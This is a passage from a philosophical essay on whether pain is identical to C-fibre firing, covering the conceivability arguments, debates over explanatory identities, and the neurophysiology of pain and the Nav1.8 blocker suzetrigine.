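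Most identity theorists reject the second premise because, on Kripke's account, water that isn't H2O seems conceivable but is impossible. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood Kripke. He argues that there could still be a world whose lakes contain some other liquid, XYZ, and that Kripke only showed that we shouldn't call that liquid "water". So the discovery that water is H2O changes how we describe some possible worlds but doesn't rule any of them out. If pain works the same way, discovering that it is C-fibre firing couldn't rule out the zombie world either. To do that, identity theorists would need a stronger kind of necessity, and Chalmers sees no reason to believe in one.

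An identity theorist can accept this and say that the connection between pain and the brain is unique. Chalmers and Jackson admit that her position is consistent, though they think she would have no other clear example of such a necessity. She can also use Nagel's point that, if the connection is necessary, our imagination would mislead us in just this case.

The other argument is Frank Jackson's, from 1982. He imagines Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and black-and-white videos. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. But if this followed from the physical facts, she could have worked it out in her room, as Chalmers thinks she could have worked out the facts about genes. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave out some facts about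 experience.

Jackson has since changed his mind, and he explains why in two of the twenty essays on the argument collected in *There's Something About Mary*. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, he writes as a physicalist but still believes that if physicalism is true, the facts about experience must follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone. He now thinks that they do, and that the story about Mary must contain a mistake.

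Jackson's reason for keeping the requirement resembles the tautology objection. If being in pain and having one's C-fibres fire are the same property, then one must guarantee the other a priori, because every property guarantees itself a priori. Papineau has written that we can conceive of duplicating someone's physical properties without duplicating her conscious ones. Jackson objects that if conscious properties are physical, this would mean duplicating her physical properties without duplicating them, which nobody can conceive of. An identity theorist can reply that she was talking about our concepts of the property, not the property itself. Jackson answers that she would then be avoiding the zombie and Mary arguments, which are about properties.

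Jackson still has to explain why the arguments are so tempting. He says that when something looks red to us, it seems to have a property that nothing in the world actually has, so it isn't surprising that we can't deduce from physics that anything has it. In a note he makes the weaker claim that our experience doesn't reveal what the property is. He also mentions pains in phantom limbs, which seem to be located where a foot used to be. But someone with a phantom pain is mistaken about where it is, and is still in pain after learning this. The comparison would need to show that we could be equally mistaken about the hurting.

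### Whether water is any different

The case against derivation depends on the contrast between pain and water. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, reject that contrast. They argue that nobody could derive even "water is H2O" from the physical facts by reasoning alone. Yet we all agree that water is physical, and we think chemists have explained it. If Block and Stalnaker are right, our inability to derive the facts about pain doesn't show that pain is non-physical or that nobody can explain it.

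Block and Stalnaker discuss a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules. Someone gives her a complete theory of physics and a description, in terms of particles, of some water boiling. They say she can't deduce that the H2O is boiling. For all she knows, she lives on a planet where the stuff people call "water" is XYZ and the process they call "boiling" is something else. If she found out that the theory was true of the stuff around her, she could conclude that this stuff was H2O, but she would be relying on experience as well as her concepts.

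Block and Stalnaker also doubt that "water" has a definition that would allow the deduction. We could try "the waterish stuff around here", where "waterish" is short for clear, liquid, drinkable and so on. But there might have been two such liquids. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people decided that there were two sorts of jade. But when doctors found various diseases behind the symptoms of rheumatism, the word came to stand for the symptoms. They don't think that knowing a language tells us in advance what to say in every such case. We are also guided by simplicity and by a preference for changing our views as little as possible.

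Block and Stalnaker give the example of "ghost heat", a non-physical stuff that does everything heat does, alongside the moving molecules. In a world with ghost heat, all the physical facts are the same as in ours, but there are two sorts of heat, so it is false that heat is the motion of molecules. They argue that we reject this possibility because it is needlessly complicated, not because we can deduce that it is false. Smart preferred the identity theory to epiphenomenalism for the same reason. If simplicity can justify an identity for heat, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify one for pain.

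On their view, we accept identities because of how much they explain. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, gives the example of ice. As H2O molecules slow down, the oxygen atom in each attracts hydrogen atoms from two others, until every oxygen atom is attached to four hydrogen atoms. The resulting lattice is more open than the liquid and therefore less dense. This explains why ice floats on water, provided that ice is the lattice and water is H2O. If ice were only correlated with the lattice, and water with H2O, we would have explained only why something correlated with ice floats on something correlated with water. Block finds the same kind of reasoning within science. Physicists used to understand entropy as a measure of the energy that is not available to do work. In the late nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann showed that it is a measure of how many ways the particles can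 be arranged without changing the total energy, and nobody says that these two quantities are merely correlated.

This is a much better description of how scientists come to accept identities than Chalmers and Jackson's. Chalmers and Jackson agree that people don't normally reach identities by deduction. They claim only that a deduction is possible in principle, and they suggest that a scientist with no reason to believe this should accept no more than a correlation.

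### Judging cases without definitions

Chalmers and Jackson agree that "water" probably has no precise definition of manageable length, but they deny that the derivation needs one. In an example they take from Edmund Gettier's work on knowledge, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true, and he has good reason for it, but most readers judge that he doesn't *know* it. They make this judgment without a definition of knowledge, which philosophers had failed to find in four decades of trying. Similarly, someone with the concept of water can judge from a sufficiently detailed description whether something is water.

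Chalmers and Jackson then answer the other examples. The woman who might be on another planet lacks only the "you are here" marker. The statement that the description is complete rules out ghost heat. We can tell now, just by thinking about the case, that if our lakes had contained equal amounts of two waterish liquids, we would have said that there were two sorts of water. Sometimes our concepts don't settle what to say, and this may have been true of rheumatism. Chalmers and Jackson think people then adjust the concept slightly, which doesn't show that we need further evidence to apply the concept we already have. We use simplicity to find out what the world is like, but the woman in the derivation already knows what it is like.

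Jackson later added an argument from the history of chemistry. The chemists who showed that water is H2O experimented on the liquid that people drink and that fills the oceans. They didn't do a further experiment to show that this liquid was water, and nobody thinks they should have. Jackson concludes that there must be some description of water, however vague, that we can know to be true of it without experiment. That description, together with the discovery that H2O fits it, implies that water is H2O. The argument is persuasive, but it may show only that nobody seriously doubted what the liquid was, which is not quite the same as knowing it a priori.

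Block and Stalnaker raised a deeper worry. When we judge an imaginary case by reflection alone, we may be relying on theories absorbed from science as well as on our concepts. Chalmers and Jackson reply by considering the belief that the world is simple. If we rely on this belief only when we judge worlds that are simple, we don't need it, because we can already tell from the full description of such a world that it is simple. If we also rely on it when we judge worlds that aren't simple, it can't justify our judgements, because it is false in those worlds.

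In *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, Polger objects that this defence depends entirely on the example about Smith. He thinks Chalmers and Jackson have assumed that our judgement about Smith comes from our concept of knowledge alone. Someone shopping for a monitor may learn what a pixel is and which monitors are better in the same conversation. She can later use all of this without further investigation, but only some of it belongs to the concept of a pixel. Polger also cites Timothy Williamson, who points out that a few philosophers think people in Smith's position do have knowledge. These philosophers may be bad judges of such cases, but they understand the word "know" as well as anyone. If our judgements about water also draw on what we know about the world, then facts about water don't follow from the physical facts and our concepts alone, and consciousness is not unusual if it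 doesn't follow from them either.

Polger is right that the example doesn't establish where our judgements come from. But he doesn't show that they *don't* come from our concepts, and the contrast between water and pain may not depend on where the judgements come from. Given a full physical description of a lake, we could tell that it contained water, whatever knowledge we used, but it isn't obvious that we could tell from a full physical description of an octopus whether it was in pain. An identity theorist could reply that we have a great deal of theory about lakes and very little about pain. That may be true, but we would then need a better theory of pain, so there would still be something to explain.

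### Could any other identity resist derivation?

Chalmers and Jackson would face a serious objection if everyone accepted some identity that had nothing to do with the mind and that nobody could derive even from complete information. It would show that an identity can be underivable without really being a law. If we looked hard and found no such identity, the one proposed for pain would seem more suspicious. The identities for water and genes don't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether they can be derived. The other obvious candidates are identities that involve names and those that involve *indexicals*, words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

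The view seems able to handle names. The astronomer Le Verrier might use "Neptune" for whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knows only that it is something her husband is looking for. He could identify Neptune from the facts about orbits, and so could she if she also knew what he intended to refer to. However, facts about intentions are facts about the mind. Chalmers and Jackson believe that these facts follow from the information they started with, but acknowledge that otherwise they would have to add them to account for words we use to refer to whatever other people refer to.

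Indexicals are a harder case for this view. Jackson discusses John Perry's example of a man spilling sugar in a supermarket. The man could know everything about how the world is, including that a certain shopper is spilling sugar, without realising that he is that shopper. "I am the man spilling sugar" is a true identity statement, but it doesn't follow from any description of the world that leaves out words like "I". Yet nobody concludes that he is something over and above the man with the sugar, or that a law of nature connects the two.

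This looks like the example an identity theorist needs. Chalmers and Jackson exclude it by adding the "you are here" marker to the starting information, and by restricting their claim about laws to facts that don't involve indexicals. They regard the marker as a minor addition. Jackson says the man knows how the world is but doesn't know everything about how *he* is. If he did, he would know that he was spilling sugar.

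It isn't obvious how much such a marker should be allowed to settle. Block gives an example from physics as it stood in the 1960s. Two neutrons can meet without harm, but a neutron and an antineutron destroy each other. Two antineutrons can also meet without harm, so if we define a neutron only by what it does, an antineutron fits the definition equally well. Lewis suggested breaking such ties by specifying which particles are found "hereabouts". Block objects that being nearby cannot be part of what makes something a neutron. His objection is to Lewis's method of definition, and Chalmers and Jackson can avoid it because their physical description may simply use the word "neutron".

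But they also admit in a note that the marker sometimes has to include what a person refers to by a word like "this". An identity theorist could ask why it shouldn't also include the fact that what the cook calls "this feeling" is the firing of her C-fibres. That would be like telling the man in the supermarket that he is the one with the torn bag. Unlike the cook, though, he can look at his own trolley and see how it could be true.

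## Can an identity explain anything if it cannot itself be explained?

If nobody can derive "pain is C-fibre firing" from the physical facts, identity theorists need some other reason to believe it. Christopher Hill, Brian McLaughlin and Ned Block argue, in much the same way, that we should believe it because it explains things. This is *inference to the best explanation*, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she concludes that a child has measles because nothing else explains the rash and fever as well. Block writes, in a passage Morris quotes, that assuming identities gives us explanations we would otherwise lack, takes away none we already have, and creates no new puzzles.

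All three also hold that an identity has no explanation of its own, so there is nothing to ask about why it is true. It isn't obvious that this is compatible with their view that an identity can contribute to an explanation.

### What the identity is supposed to explain

Hill and McLaughlin start from the correlation between pain and C-fibre firing, and suppose that it would hold even in situations that never arise. If the two are the same thing, nobody could have one without the other.

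Block is more interested in causes. His example is the fact that water freezes when we cool it. Physicists can explain what the molecules do, but their explanation doesn't mention water, temperature or freezing. To get from the molecules to the pond, we need three identities:

1. Lowering the mean kinetic energy of H2O molecules makes them form a lattice.
2. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy.
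3. Water is H2O.
4. Freezing is the formation of the lattice.
5. So lowering the temperature of water makes it freeze.

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, give a parallel case for the mind. A short, loud noise frightens someone. Suppose that hearing the noise goes with one kind of activity in the auditory cortex, that the fear goes with another kind further forward in the brain, and that neuroscientists can explain chemically how the first activity causes the second. If the hearing and the fear *are* these activities, the neuroscientists have also explained why hearing the noise causes fear. (The anatomy is only for illustration. In real brains the two activities might both be effects of something else.)

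Identities may also explain particular occurrences. David-Hillel Ruben, whom Morris quotes, says that we can explain why a gas has a certain temperature by citing the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Similarly, we could explain why the cook is in pain now by saying that her C-fibres are firing and that pain is C-fibre firing.

### Kim's objection

In 1966 Jaegwon Kim described how identities could explain correlations, but he rejected the idea in a 2005 chapter, *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work*. By then he thought an identity explains nothing by itself and only lets us describe in new words a fact we have already explained.

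Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig illustrate this with the comics artist Jean Giraud, who also worked under the name Moebius. Suppose a geneticist has explained why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall, and someone asks why Moebius is 1.75 metres tall. We can answer once we learn that Moebius is Giraud, but the explanation comes entirely from the genetics. Since there is one man with one height, the identity only shows us that we had already explained the height in question. Kim would say the same about the pond. The physicist explained why the lattice formed, the forming of the lattice was the freezing, and the three identities only let us restate her explanation in everyday words.

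This reasoning seems to depend on two principles. The first is that if *a* is *b*, then *a*'s having some property is the same fact as *b*'s having it. The second is that no fact can help explain itself. Together they imply that Giraud's height can't help explain Moebius's height, since they are one fact described in two ways.

Block replies that whether we have explained something depends on how we describe it. A person can know that the pond froze without knowing that a lattice formed, although these are the same event. He thinks explaining is like knowing in this way, so someone who has explained why the lattice formed has not yet explained why the pond froze. He concedes that Kim is right in one sense of "explain", but says he needs only the other. Morris points out that this shows how identities could explain things, but does not yet show that they explain them better than anything else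 would.

Block seems right about what people ordinarily want from an explanation. A child who asks why the pond froze won't be satisfied by a lecture on H2O lattices if nobody tells her what they have to do with ice. But his reply also helps those who think something about pain remains to be explained. On his view, explaining why the cook's C-fibres are firing does not yet explain why she hurts.

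Jared Bates has a different reply to Kim. He thinks the talk of translating explanations doesn't fit the correlation between pain and the brain, because there we have no earlier explanation to translate. We can deduce the correlation from the identity alone:

1. Pain is C-fibre firing.
2. Suppose the cook is in pain. Then, by line 1, her C-fibres are firing.
3. Suppose instead that her C-fibres are firing. Then, by line 1, she is in pain.
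4. So she is in pain if and only if her C-fibres are firing, and the same goes for everyone else.

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig reply on Kim's behalf that if the identity is true, the correlation is the fact that people's C-fibres are firing when and only when their C-fibres are firing. Nobody needs an explanation of that, so the identity shows that there was nothing to explain rather than explaining the correlation.

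They think this ruins Hill and McLaughlin's argument, because the identity can hardly be inferred as the best explanation of something that needs no explanation. But this may be too quick, because a hypothesis can gain support by removing a puzzle as well as by solving it. When the two groups of historians compared their lists of events for Twain and Clemens, the match was excellent evidence that there was only one man, even though the match is unsurprising if there was only one man. The real difficulty is that we would expect exactly the same correlation if the dualist's law were true. Identity theorists therefore can't rely on the correlation alone, and have to say why their hypothesis is better than the dualist's.

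### Morris's dilemma

Morris asks what an identity statement must be like for identity theorists to use it as they do. If "water is H2O" states only the fact that a certain thing is itself, as Papineau says, then that fact may well have no explanation, but it also plays no part in explaining why the pond froze. If we replace the third line of Block's derivation with "water is water", we can no longer reach any conclusion about water. It would also be hard to see why anyone should have to justify an identity by its explanatory benefits, since nobody needs evidence that a thing is itself.

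Suppose instead that the statement is informative. Then it can help to explain why the pond froze, because it takes us from one description of what happened to another. But identity statements can take us from one description to another in other arguments too. For example:

1. Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne.
2. Samuel Langhorne is Samuel Clemens.
3. So Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

Identity theorists explain why the cook is in pain by saying that her C-fibres are firing and that C-fibre firing is pain. If the identity is true, the conclusion that she is in pain states the same fact as the premise about her C-fibres, in different words. Identity theorists still count this as an explanation, so they can't dismiss the argument about Twain on the grounds that it only restates the fact that a certain man is himself. Morris concludes that if identities can explain things, at least some of them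 can also be explained, and it makes sense to ask for an explanation.

Morris grants the objection that it sounds odd to say that Twain is Clemens because he is Langhorne and Langhorne is Clemens, but finds it just as odd to say that there is water in the glass because there is H2O in it and water is H2O. Another objection is that any two of the identities among Twain, Langhorne and Clemens would explain the third, so each identity would both explain and be explained by the others. But the water explanation can also be reversed. If the presence of H2O explains the presence of water, then by the same reasoning the presence of water explains the presence of H2O.

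A better objection relies on a distinction that Carrara and Azzano draw. When we say that the Smiths are home because their lights are on, we are giving a reason to believe that they are home, not explaining why they are. The argument about Twain seems similar, since it might convince someone that Twain was Clemens but doesn't explain why he was. The argument about the cook looks more like an explanation, because one of its premises describes what was happening in her nerves. That difference may be real, but it suggests that the explanation came from the firing and that the identity only connected the firing to the word "pain", which is what Kim said.

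### What this does to the tautology objection

Someone who makes the tautology objection has to support its first premise, that pain is C-fibre firing. If she supports it in Block's way, she has to agree that what counts as an explanation depends on how we describe things. But then the second step of her objection fails. Asking why C-fibre firing is pain no longer amounts to asking why C-fibre firing is C-fibre firing, because the two questions describe one fact differently, and by her own account an answer to one need not answer the other.

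She could side with Kim and hold that we explain facts, however we describe them. That would save the second step, but she could then no longer say that the identity explains the correlation, and she would need another reason to believe the first premise. Lewis's definition of "pain" gives him such a reason, but Papineau and Block reject that definition, so they face this difficulty.

Morris doesn't think any of this refutes the identity theory. The premises of a good explanation don't have to be beyond question. We use laws of nature to explain things, and it makes sense to ask why a law holds even if nobody will ever find out. If pain is C-fibre firing, we can explain facts about pain in physical terms without extra laws connecting the physical with the mental. Morris thinks this closes an explanatory gap in a perfectly good sense, even if we can still ask why the identity holds.

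He also thinks identity theorists are better off without the claim that nobody can sensibly ask why an identity holds. Most people find it sensible to ask why C-fibre firing should be pain. If such questions never made sense for true identities, the fact that people find this one sensible would be evidence that pain is something else. This is how Levine's "gappy" identities create a problem for physicalists. If such questions make sense for all identities, there is no such evidence, and Levine would have to show that the question about pain is sensible in some way that the question about water is not.

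Finally, Morris admits that explanations like the one about Twain are shallow. Nobody would doubt that Twain was Clemens just because they lacked such an explanation. Morris therefore accepts that Papineau can say the identity of pain with a brain state needs no more explanation than Twain's identity with Clemens, but he doesn't accept that this is because identities can't have explanations.

This is a reasonable defence of the identity theory, though it gives up the tautology objection in its original form. It may also make the problem look easier than it is. If we tried to explain why pain is C-fibre firing by a chain of identities, as with Twain, one link would have to join a description of how pain feels to a description of the brain, and people would ask the same question about that link.

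Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig are less generous than Morris. They agree that an identity substantial enough to explain the correlation is also substantial enough to need an explanation. But the theorists they criticise say it has none. If so, the identity is a brute fact and, as Chalmers and Jackson argued, plays the same part in our explanations as a dualist's law.

Hill and McLaughlin say that the identity theory is still simpler, because it needs fewer basic laws and only one kind of property. The first advantage is doubtful if we count identities as brute facts. The dualist needs a law for each kind of experience, but the identity theorist needs an identity for each, so they have the same number of unexplained principles. The second advantage remains, since one property is fewer than two whether or not anyone can explain why there is only one. This second advantage is close to the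 reason Smart gave in 1959, and it doesn't require identities to explain anything.

### Dependence and natures

Wilhelm (2021) proposes another account of how an identity explains in *The Counteridentical Account of Explanatory Identities*. Roughly, the identity of A with B explains a fact if that fact would not have held had A not been B. This works well for the historians. Their lists would not have matched if Twain had not been Clemens, so the identity explains the match.

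According to Kripke, Twain could not have been anyone other than Clemens, and this creates a problem for the account. On most theories of such conditionals, any statement that begins "if Twain had not been Clemens" is trivially true because it starts from something impossible. It would be true that the lists would not have matched, but also that the Mississippi would have run dry, so the identity would also explain why the river has not run dry. Kocurek observes in *Counteridenticals* that statements of this sort don't generally seem trivial, and he criticizes several attempts to account for this. Wilhelm needs a theory on which they are not trivial.

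Even with such a theory, it is unclear what his account would imply about pain, because we would have to decide whether pain and C-fibre firing would still have occurred together if they had been two things. An identity theorist might say that they wouldn't. A dualist will say that they are two things, and that they occur together because of a law. His account also seems to support Morris. If Langhorne had not been Clemens, then presumably Twain would not have been Clemens either, so one identity would explain another.

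McGinn reads "water is H2O" as giving the nature of water, and he would say that everyone in this dispute has confused statements of this kind with plain identity statements. He agrees with Kim that a plain identity statement, such as "Clark Kent is Superman", explains nothing, but he would rather call discoveries like the one about water "theoretical explications" than "theoretical identities". He even doubts that water is identical to its nature. A reader of his blog post supports him with an argument that the reader attributes to Johnston: if water were identical to H2O, then snow would be too, and water would be snow. This argument isn't very strong, since an identity theorist can say that snow is H2O in a particular form, just as it is water in a particular form.

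McGinn's distinction would account for something Morris left unresolved, which is why it seems right to explain the water in the glass by the H2O and wrong to do the reverse. H2O is the nature of water, and not the other way round. But McGinn's reading doesn't support the tautology objection. If "pain is C-fibre firing" states the nature of pain, then asking why pain has that nature is not asking why a thing is itself. Perhaps nobody can explain why a thing has the nature it has, but that claim needs its own argument, which the triviality of "pain is pain" doesn't provide.

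### How scientists use identities

Kim also objected that scientists don't explain correlations by identities. He said they usually find a single underlying process or show that the correlated things have a common cause. McLaughlin offered a counterexample. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, and concluded that light consists of electromagnetic waves. According to McLaughlin, this identity explains why the two always occur in the same places at the same times.

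Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, thinks both of them have misdescribed what scientists do. Maxwell used the identity of light and electromagnetic waves to explain why they have the same speed. The fact that they always occur together played no part in his reasoning, and would not have been enough to justify his conclusion that they are identical. That conclusion remained a hypothesis until the 1880s, when Heinrich Hertz found that electromagnetic waves reflect, bend and interfere with one another as light does.

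Eronen gives a more recent example from research on the eye. In 1969 Barlow and Levick described peculiar cells in the cat's retina that made up less than 1% of its ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. These cells responded sluggishly to light, and their response rose steadily as the light got brighter. Much later, other researchers found ganglion cells in mammals that contain a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, and respond to light even without signals from the rods and cones. These cells were also rare, at about 1 to 3% of ganglion cells, and sluggish, and they responded more to brighter light. It seems very likely that they are the cells Barlow and Levick had found, but when Eronen wrote, nobody had checked whether the two groups shared all their other properties.

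In both cases scientists proposed an identity because two things had similar properties, then looked for other properties they should share. Eronen says that "pain is C-fibre firing" is different, because philosophers propose it only to explain why the two occur together, and no experiment could distinguish it from a dualist's law linking them. He adds that properties which always occur together are often distinct. For example, particles have half-integer spin, a quantum property, if and only if they are fermions, but he denies that having such spin is the same as being a fermion. He concludes only that this argument gives no new reason to believe the identity theory, not that the theory is false.

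His account of the science is convincing, but he may underestimate what pain and C-fibre firing have in common. He says they don't have the same causal role, because nobody can analyse the feel of pain in causal terms. That would show that "pain" has no causal definition, but pain could still have causes and effects. The hot pan seems to cause both the cook's pain and the firing, and her pain seems to make her pull her hand away, as the firing does. Papineau uses these shared properties as evidence, much as Maxwell used the speed of light.

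Fazekas gives an example that comes closer to what Eronen wants. He proposes that the simplest qualities in our experience are certain representations in the perceptual system, which the brain's central processes can use but can't break down into parts. His evidence is that people can't find any structure in their simplest experiences, just as the central processes can't extract any from these representations. He calls this a "prior identity". Scientists would assume it without explaining it, and they would be justified in doing so if it let them discover and explain further likenesses between the two. If it did, that would be good evidence that he had matched the right experiences with the right brain states. But a dualist could accept every one of these likenesses and say that a law produces it.

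### Arguing from causes

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think that identity theorists should stop relying on the correlation and argue from what experiences do. Papineau has put the argument this way:

1. Conscious states have physical effects. For example, pain makes people pull their hands away.
2. Every physical effect has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
3. These effects don't have two separate causes, each enough to produce them.
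4. So conscious states are physical.

This argument avoids the problem with the correlation. If pain is C-fibre firing, it is trivial that the two occur together, but it is not trivial that pain makes the cook pull her hand away. Dualists also can't match the identity theorist here by adding a law. They have to reject one of the argument's first three lines.

It also offers a way to keep the tautology objection. An identity theorist who argues from causes doesn't need the identity to explain anything, so she can accept Kim's view that we explain facts, however we describe them. She can then insist that asking why C-fibre firing is pain is asking why a thing is itself. But she must then also say that once the physicist has explained the lattice, a child who still asks why the pond froze has no further fact to ask about and only needs help with the vocabulary.

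Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig also think Papineau has to accept Lewis's position. If we know what pain typically causes, they say, we can describe pain as the state with those effects, and physiologists can then look for that state, as Lewis proposed. But Papineau can still reply that pain's effects are only evidence of what pain is, not part of what "pain" means.

Experiments bear on some of the argument's premises more than others. Physiologists would have evidence against the second premise if they found a hand pulling away from a pan when nothing in the nerves and muscles was enough to move it. The first premise is harder to test because, as Smart saw, no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism.

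## How much of the way pain feels can its mechanism explain?

Both sides in the dispute about identities accept that physiologists can explain a good deal about pain. We can see how much physiologists have explained so far by tracing the effects of the cook's burn from her hand to her brain.

### From the hand to the brain

The hot pan first acts on *nociceptors*, nerve endings that respond to things that could damage the body. Polger and Sufka (2004), in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, describe separate kinds for pressure, heat, and irritating chemicals, including some the body makes itself. This helps explain why a burn feels different from a finger caught in a door. Some nociceptors respond to more than one of these. Capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers, acts on a receptor that also responds to heat, which is presumably why chilli feels hot.

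When a nociceptor responds, positively charged particles flow into it. If enough enter, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in, and an electrical pulse travels along the nerve fibre. *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (Bravo, Ajala and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of sodium channel. Three of them, Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and Nav1.9, occur mainly in nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, especially those that detect injury. Nav1.7 plays a large part in starting each pulse, and Nav1.8 helps the nerve fire repeatedly. Some people with a variant of the Nav1.7 gene cannot feel pain, while people with other variants have attacks of burning pain.

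The rate of firing helps to explain how much a burn hurts. Researchers who recorded from these fibres found that more firing went with higher pain ratings. The rating is roughly proportional to the strength of the stimulus raised to a power between 3 and 3.5, so doubling the strength multiplies the rating by about 8 to 11.

The pulses travel along two kinds of fibre. A-delta fibres have a fatty coating and carry pulses at roughly ten metres a second or more. C-fibres are thinner, have no coating, and carry them at about one metre a second. If the cook's hand is 80 centimetres from her spinal cord, the A-delta pulses arrive within a tenth of a second and the C-fibre pulses take most of a second. This matches people's reports of a sharp pain in a definite spot followed by a duller, more diffuse one. Real C-fibres therefore contribute mainly to the second pain.

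In the spinal cord, the fibres pass the signal to other nerve cells. Some cells there can dampen it, which is called *gating* and may be why rubbing a bruise makes it hurt less. Changes in the spinal cord also help to explain why injured skin becomes so sensitive. After a long-lasting injury, some touch fibres start to release the same kind of chemical signal as pain fibres, so a light touch hurts. If some of the dampening cells die, things that already hurt will hurt more. Circuits in the spinal cord can also start to pull the cook's hand away before any signal reaches her cortex, so we can explain the first part of her behaviour by the mechanism alone, without mentioning how the burn feels.

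The signal then goes to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to several areas of the cortex. Neighbouring fibres connect to neighbouring cells at each stage, so the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch as well as pain, contains a map of the body. Polger and Sufka conclude that the map's layout explains where a pain seems to be. It explains how the brain can tell a burnt hand from a burnt foot, but the active cells are in the cook's head and her pain seems to be in her hand. A fuller explanation would have to include how her brain uses the map, for example to guide her other hand to the burn.

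### How strong a pain is and how bad it is

Two other areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, seem to have more to do with how unpleasant a pain is. In a 1997 experiment that Polger and Sufka describe, hypnotised volunteers held a hand in painfully hot water. The experimenters suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant, without changing how strong it seemed. Scans of blood flow showed that activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness. In a later experiment, the suggestions changed how strong the pain seemed but not how unpleasant it was, and the largest change was in the somatosensory cortex.

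A stroke can separate the unpleasantness of pain from its sensory qualities more drastically. One 57-year-old man had stroke damage to the part of his somatosensory cortex that serves the left hand. When doctors aimed a painful laser at his left foot, he felt ordinary pain. When they aimed it at his left hand, at three times the intensity, he felt no pain, but he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder and wanted to avoid it. He couldn't say what the feeling was like or exactly where it was.

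Neurologists have also described roughly the opposite condition, called *pain asymbolia*. After brain damage, often to the insula, a few patients say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind it. They may even smile, and they make little effort to pull away.

These conclusions rest on small experiments and rare patients. The anterior cingulate is also active during many tasks that aren't unpleasant, so activity there cannot be the same thing as unpleasantness. But the cases suggest that the feel of pain has parts, and that damage can remove one without the other. Anyone who identifies "the way pain feels" with a brain state therefore has to specify which part.

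Other researchers have looked for a pattern of activity across the whole brain. In 2013 Tor Wager and his colleagues described one that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with more than 90% accuracy and weakened when volunteers received an opioid. A doctor might one day use such a "signature" to detect pain in someone who cannot speak. The doctor could rely on the pattern because it accompanies pain, without knowing why it does.

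### Blocking one channel

Understanding even part of the mechanism of pain can help people develop treatments, such as the painkiller suzetrigine. Most older drugs that block sodium channels act on many kinds at once, including those in the heart and brain. Suzetrigine is more than 31,000 times as selective for the sodium channel Nav1.8 as for any other kind. In laboratory tests it made human pain nerves fire less often, and American regulators have approved it for moderate to severe acute pain.

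Suzetrigine reduces pain in patients, but only modestly. In two trials with more than 2,000 patients in total, people took suzetrigine, a placebo, or an opioid combined with paracetamol for 48 hours after surgery. After a tummy tuck, the median time for pain to fall by two points out of ten was 119 minutes with suzetrigine and 480 minutes with the placebo. After bunion surgery, the times were 240 and 480 minutes. In *Suzetrigine (a NaV1.8 inhibitor) versus placebo for acute postoperative pain*, Alvarez-Aguilar and Picado-Loaiza (2026) combined four trials with 1,584 patients and found that pain after 48 hours was about one point lower with suzetrigine than with the placebo. They warn that many patients might not notice a difference this small.

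Suzetrigine did no better than the opioid combination after a tummy tuck and did worse after bunion surgery. In a trial for a kind of sciatica, pain fell by 2.02 points with suzetrigine and by 1.98 with the placebo. Bravo and colleagues also point out that patients in the surgical trials could take ibuprofen, which makes it harder to tell how much of the pain relief came from suzetrigine.

Still, researchers predicted from the channel's place in the pathway that blocking it would reduce pain, and a drug that blocks it did reduce pain after surgery. The drug weakens the signal before it reaches the spinal cord, so its success doesn't help explain why the signals that do reach the brain hurt. A dualist and an identity theorist would both expect the drug to work.

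### Three things to explain

Someone who asks why the cook's burn feels the way it does might want to know why her pains differ from one another in the ways they do, why her state feels like pain and not like an itch, or why it feels like anything at all.

The mechanism best explains why pains differ. When psychologists asked people to sort and rate words for pain, the words fell into groups, such as "hot", "burning" and "searing" for heat, and "pinching", "cramping" and "crushing" for pressure. Within each group, the words ranged from mild to excruciating. Physiologists can match many of these differences to differences in receptors, nerve fibres and firing. They have much more to find out, but nobody has given a good reason to think they will reach a limit.

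Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) helps explain why this part is easier. Two cooks can agree that a burn hurts more than a pinprick and that the pain of the burn spreads. But Kleiner thinks they can't find out whether the burn feels the same to both. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if nobody can tell whether two people share it. He argues that because people can't refer to such an aspect in common, an ordinary scientific model can't refer to it either. An identity theorist would reply that if the feel of a burn is a brain state, we can compare how it feels to two people by comparing their brains. So we have to decide whether the identity theory is true before we accept that the feel of a burn is non-collatable.

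Pain and itch can both start in C-fibres, but they lead to different behaviour, since we scratch an itch and pull away from a burn. If physiologists found the fibres and spinal cells that make the difference, they could explain why the cook pulls her hand away instead of scratching it. It is less clear that this would explain why she feels pain and not an itch, unless how a state feels is connected to what it makes people do.

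Describing the pathway leaves open why the burn feels like anything. Each stage passes a signal to the next, and we can explain every step without mentioning a feeling. Complicated processing can also happen without any feeling, as when the spinal cord starts to move the hand. Several writers have nevertheless argued that we can explain more than this.

### Polger and Sufka on closing the gap

Polger and Sufka think that what we know about the pathway already justifies us in identifying sensations with brain processes. They argue that two kinds are the same if they have the same *identity conditions*, the conditions that something must meet to belong to a kind. If physiologists can match pain's type, strength, timing, location and unpleasantness with features of the mechanism, we have evidence that pain and the mechanism have the same identity conditions. They say that if we are justified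 in believing the identity, we are justified in denying that there is an explanatory gap.

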